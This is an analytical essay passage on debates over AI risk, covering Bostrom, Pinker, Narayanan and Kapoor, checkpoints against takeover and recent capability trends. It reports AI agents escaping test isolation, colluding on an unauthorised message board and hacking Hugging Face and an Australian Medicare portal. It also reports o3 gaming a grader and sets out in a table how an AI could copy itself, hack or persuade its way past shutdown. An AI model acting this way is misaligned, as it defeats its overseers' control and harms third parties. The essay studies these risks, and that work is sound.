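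The 97% figure, like Jones's cutoffs, comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom's other models also allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is usually short when the initial risk is low. It is also short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when the risk starts high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Old or ill people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait.

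Bostrom's models make these delays too short because they give everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. An average of 40 remaining years requires an annual chance of 2.5%, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people have decades of low risk ahead of them, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his models imply.

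If the initial risk is 20% and the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait under his basic formula is about eight months. With death rates close to the real ones, the same reasoning gives a wait of roughly ten years.

Even with the higher death rate, Bostrom often finds that a pause is worthwhile. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore recommends building the system quickly and being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work towards less careful developers or become permanent. But a well-run pause would save lives on average, even if future people count for nothing, and it would still be a form of murder under Andreessen's definition.

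## Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor on making AI safe like other machines

In his models, Bostrom assumes some chance that AI will kill everyone and calculates how long people should wait for that chance to fall. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks most stories about how AI could kill everyone are preposterous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control with ordinary engineering, law and policy, as they did with electricity and the internet. Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor all grant that AI can do serious harm, but they deny that it needs a different kind of caution from other powerful machines.

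### Pinker's argument in 2018

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that the fear of AI rests on two mistakes. The first is to confuse being intelligent with wanting power. Evolution gave people both intelligence and ambition, but an engineer can build a machine that solves problems and has no ambition. The second is to imagine that intelligence can grow without limit and solve any problem. However clever a system is, it can only use what it knows about the world, and learning more takes observation and experiment.

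Pinker also thought the usual AI disaster stories contradict themselves. In the best known, engineers tell an AI to make paperclips and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker replied that engineers smart enough to build such a machine would be unlikely to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to outwit humanity would be unlikely to misunderstand a simple request.

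The reply about testing is the better of the two. A machine can understand a request and still do something else, as the later versions of o3 did when they followed the grader rather than the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

Pinker expected AI to become safe the way other machines have, with engineers developing it gradually, testing it before use and correcting its faults. He quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. But Russell has warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he was describing what AI research ought to become. The philosopher Émile Torres contacted several people Pinker had quoted and accused Pinker of misrepresenting their views. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019),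 a blog post that introduced Pinker's reply, treated the dispute over AI as a difference of opinion.

Steam boilers became safe, as Pinker would expect, but this took a disaster and a law. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote safety rules for boilers, and about ten years after the explosion American engineers published a national code. Engineers could make boilers safer because they could examine a burst one, find the weak part and strengthen it.

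AI developers train a model rather than assemble it from parts whose purpose they know, and they often can't explain why it behaves as it does. Unlike a bridge, a model could also behave differently when it is being inspected, so a test shows only how it behaved during the test.

Pinker also warned that constant talk of doom does harm. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres replied that some writers on catastrophe had considered this problem and offered reasons for hope along with their warnings. The survey can't show that warnings cause resignation, since gloomy people may be more likely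 to believe them. A warning can also be correct even if it discourages people.

### The exchange with Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward showmanship. He instead offered four arguments, the first of which repeats his point from 2018. He wrote that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine, whereas any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.

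Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs only the much simpler claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

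He also defended the idea that intelligence is a general quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The same seems to hold for AI. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in either task.

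Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate, the AI critic Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out that two trophies plus one makes three. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that making the models bigger would not fix such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and his allies were "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders" than by its abilities.

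In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and evening must also have been alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

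Alexander is a little hard on the 2023 remark, because doubting exponential improvement is a weaker claim than predicting a stall. But the remark was still wrong, because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since then.

These failed forecasts count against Pinker's judgment about AI, but they don't refute his claim that intelligence has limits. Someone can prove a theorem by thought alone, but to find out whether a drug works, they have to give it to patients and wait. His claim doesn't show that AI is safe, though, because a system that is bad at many things could still do enormous harm if it were good enough at, say, breaking into computers and deceiving people.

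Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called their most likely year, was only about six weeks away. This conflates two dates. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, whereas 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of AI that could do nearly all mental work as well as people.

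Pinker has a better complaint about Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which were one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points".

Pinker is right that these figures express judgment, but so do low ones, because nobody can calculate this probability from known failure rates the way Rasmussen's team did for core melts. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is zero if Pinker is right and 20% if he is wrong. To put the overall risk below 1%, she has to be more than 95% sure that he is right.

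People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a number. Alexander points out elsewhere that 72% of AI researchers in the 2024 survey said safety research should have a higher priority. According to Robbins, Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

Robbins also reports that Pinker finds it reassuring that AI depends on people for chips and electricity. Pinker made a blunter version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that anyone can imagine an evil, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, and that the answer is "don't build one".

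In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument, which holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several points at which people could stop it. They draw on an essay by Blake Richards and three others, who argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to run the economy that sustains it. They also quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

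The argument depends on people recognising the danger at one of these points while they can still act on it. The table lists the five checkpoints Swoboda and colleagues identify, what each requires and how it might fail.

| Checkpoint | What has to be true | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | Developers see the danger beforehand and agree to stop | New abilities take them by surprise, or competition makes them hurry |
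| Keeping control of its power and chips | It can't get these without our consent | It earns money, or persuades people to help |
| Declining to automate the whole economy | People notice where automation is leading | Companies hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason |
| Keeping it away from weapons | It needs our permission to use them | It hacks into military or laboratory systems |
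| Switching it off | People notice in time and can reach every copy | It copies itself, or makes a shutdown too costly |

Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the last four checkpoints, because they define a superintelligence as something much better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Pinker could fairly object that this definition assumes what he denies. But an AI could get past these checkpoints without being all-powerful. It would only have to be better at hacking or persuasion than the people guarding them, and some people already steal secrets or talk their way into secure buildings.

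Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is more promising, though they point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that thousands of people called for in 2023. Since then Anthropic has delayed a major training run for safety reasons, which shows that a company can stop at this checkpoint, at least for a few months.

Like a reactor's safety systems, the checkpoints are reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints worked 80% of the time and failed independently, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 times. But suppose that one time in ten, companies or governments are so afraid of losing a race that they ignore every warning. Then the chance that all five fail is at least 10%.

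The other argument is that AI can endanger humanity only in combination with human frailty, meaning the ignorance, carelessness and malice of the people who build, use and regulate it. Its defenders conclude that we can deal with the danger by correcting these weaknesses, which is worth doing anyway, so research on an AI takeover needs few extra resources.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that disasters always require human frailty. Separate teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when their work is combined. A defender can answthat combining the work carelessly was itself a human failing. But if we attribute every technological disaster to human frailty, telling people to correct human frailty is no more useful than telling them to prevent disasters. They would still have to find out which mistakes matter most, which may require studying how an AI could take over.

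The argument also assumes that people can correct their weaknesses well enough and soon enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong. This disagreement gives us little reason to be confident that people will spot the crucial mistake in time, especially if they get only one chance.

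### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most developed case for treating AI like other machines in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

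Narayanan and Kapoor's main idea is that technical progress affects society in stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. People and firms decide whether to adopt these products, and those that do eventually reorganise their work around them. Delays at each stage mean that a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change outside it.

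Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the building so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

AI has faced similar delays. Narayanan observes in slides for a World Bank conference that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Prospect magazine reports two more of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than people expected because roads produce so many unusual situations, and hospital programs that predict dangerous conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that one widely used program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a Michigan hospital.

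Narayanan also reports in his slides that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He notes that Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a profession that forecasters now expect to grow for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce the thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Society therefore has many opportunities to step in and can worry less about how fast the models improve.

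*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that it resembles earlier technologies. Another objection is that electricity couldn't help factory owners redesign their factories, whereas AI might help its users adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a central dispute between people who expect rapid change and those who expect slow change.

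The argument that adoption will be slow is also much stronger for jobs than for catastrophes, because a criminal can use a program right away even if a hospital may take years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the economy but not about safety. They write that the danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

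They recommend resilience, as Wildavsky did. To defend against cyberattacks, they want to use AI to search for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward experts who report flaws. To defend against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Like Michał Zalewski, they point out that society has already coped with automated bug-finding tools. They concede that the early internet gave attackers such an advantage that 15-year-olds could shut down major websites.

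They oppose limiting who may release AI as a way to keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the basic methods for building AI are widely known, and they expect rivals to catch up with the best models within months. To keep control, a government would have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, and the restrictions would grow as the technology improved. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then make them all useless at once, and society would have prepared no other defence.

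They also recall that the American government once treated encryption as a weapon. It restricted encryption exports and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

This is a strong case against relying on restriction alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while giving orders to a few companies is simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". The argument that society can absorb a shock depends on good defences that still have to be built. A few months' delay can be valuable if people use the time to build them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before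 release could give defenders that time.

Resilience can't help if a disaster leaves nobody to recover, so their case also depends on AI remaining a tool. They expect this partly because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in most kinds of work. Chess is an exception in Narayanan's slides, because computers beat people by calculating further. Extra calculation doesn't remove the limits on writing well, and medical research needs knowledge that only experiments can supply.

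Proving theorems now looks much more like chess than like medical research. Breaking into computers probably does too, since a program can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. A few dangerous skills could be enough to cause a disaster, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most work is not like chess.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI beginning to improve itself in a rapid cycle. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "losing sleep over it". Two months later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down.

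### Fast progress and slow change

The claim that invention is fast but adoption is slow leads to testable predictions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes four signs that AI is still behaving like an ordinary technology: simple trends continue to predict its performance; shortages of computing power, energy and data still limit it; audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm; and workplaces, schools and the law adapt within years.

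AI no longer passes the first test comfortably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. It had originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which would have brought them to about seven hours by then. It now estimates that they double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

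Performance has also risen on work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model still fell short on most projects, but its success rate was about sixteen times that of the best agent a year earlier.

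In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but even he predicted that AI would solve only 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

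Pinker's low expectations were therefore typical. Todd's results also make it harder to dismiss the company leaders' forecasts of AI progress as sales talk, though predicting AI's capabilities well doesn't show that someone can predict disasters.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor better. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported no widespread job losses, although employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs that AI hardly affects.

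Everyday life has changed even less. After a few weeks away for his wedding, Lambert (2026) wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all, and called it "a rounding error in everyday life". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

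These findings don't settle how quickly change will come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that AI faces lower barriers than earlier technologies did. The lack of a large effect on the economy could mean that adoption is slow, or it could be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the benefits show up in the statistics. Electricity might similarly have seemed disappointing to an economist looking at factories in 1900.

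So far, models have improved much faster than most people expected, while the labour market has changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. That combination gives workers and schools time to adjust. But it could be dangerous where AI can act before anyone adopts it, because society may have few defences by the time models are powerful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many people Lambert met had heard of the incident but didn't know what to make of it.

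On one reading, the safeguards failed in the way that worries Pinker's critics. Isolating a dangerous system during a test is ordinary safety engineering, and OpenAI had strong reasons to get it right, but the agents got out and did something nobody had asked them to do.

The incident also poses a problem for the claim that risks appear at deployment, because the agents were in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that setting agents to work on a task is a kind of deployment, even inside a company. But the claim would then be much less reassuring, because customers, courts and regulators can influence a product on sale, while only the developer can stop an experiment that outsiders know nothing about.

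Optimists can read the break-in as a warning that society could survive. Hugging Face was not destroyed, outside investigators worked out what had happened, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Amodei cited it when he asked the industry to slow down. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Pinker would expect this response, since people made boilers and reactors safer in much the same way.

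A second case shows that nobody can take the warning for granted. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". When Eric Schmidt asks whether people would notice, he assumes that those who notice will promptly tell those who can act.

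In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes the Medicare breach as proof that AI's real danger is mundane, and says that the companies' obsession with a coming "machine god" is making it worse. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) reports what Kaplan thinks the incidents did and didn't show. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) names the Hugging Face break-in as one of two triggers for September's alarm about AI, and blames both the alarm and the hype on misleading metaphors.

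Korman is right that neither incident required a superintelligence, and that better security would help regardless of one's views on extinction. His claim that fear of doom makes ordinary dangers worse needs more evidence. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had distracted people from present harms. In 2024, for instance, the governor of California signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

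The mundane explanation and the alarming one can also both be true. Weak security let the agents out, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them then attacked another company. Better security will contain agents like these, but it may not contain much more capable ones that behave the same way.

The warning is useful only if developers learn to control such agents before the agents become much harder to control. Boiler makers had about ten years between the Brockton explosion and the national code, and boilers in 1915 were not much more powerful than in 1905. If METR's trend continues, the time horizons of AI agents will grow about tenfold in the next year, and California's lawsuit could easily last longer than a year.
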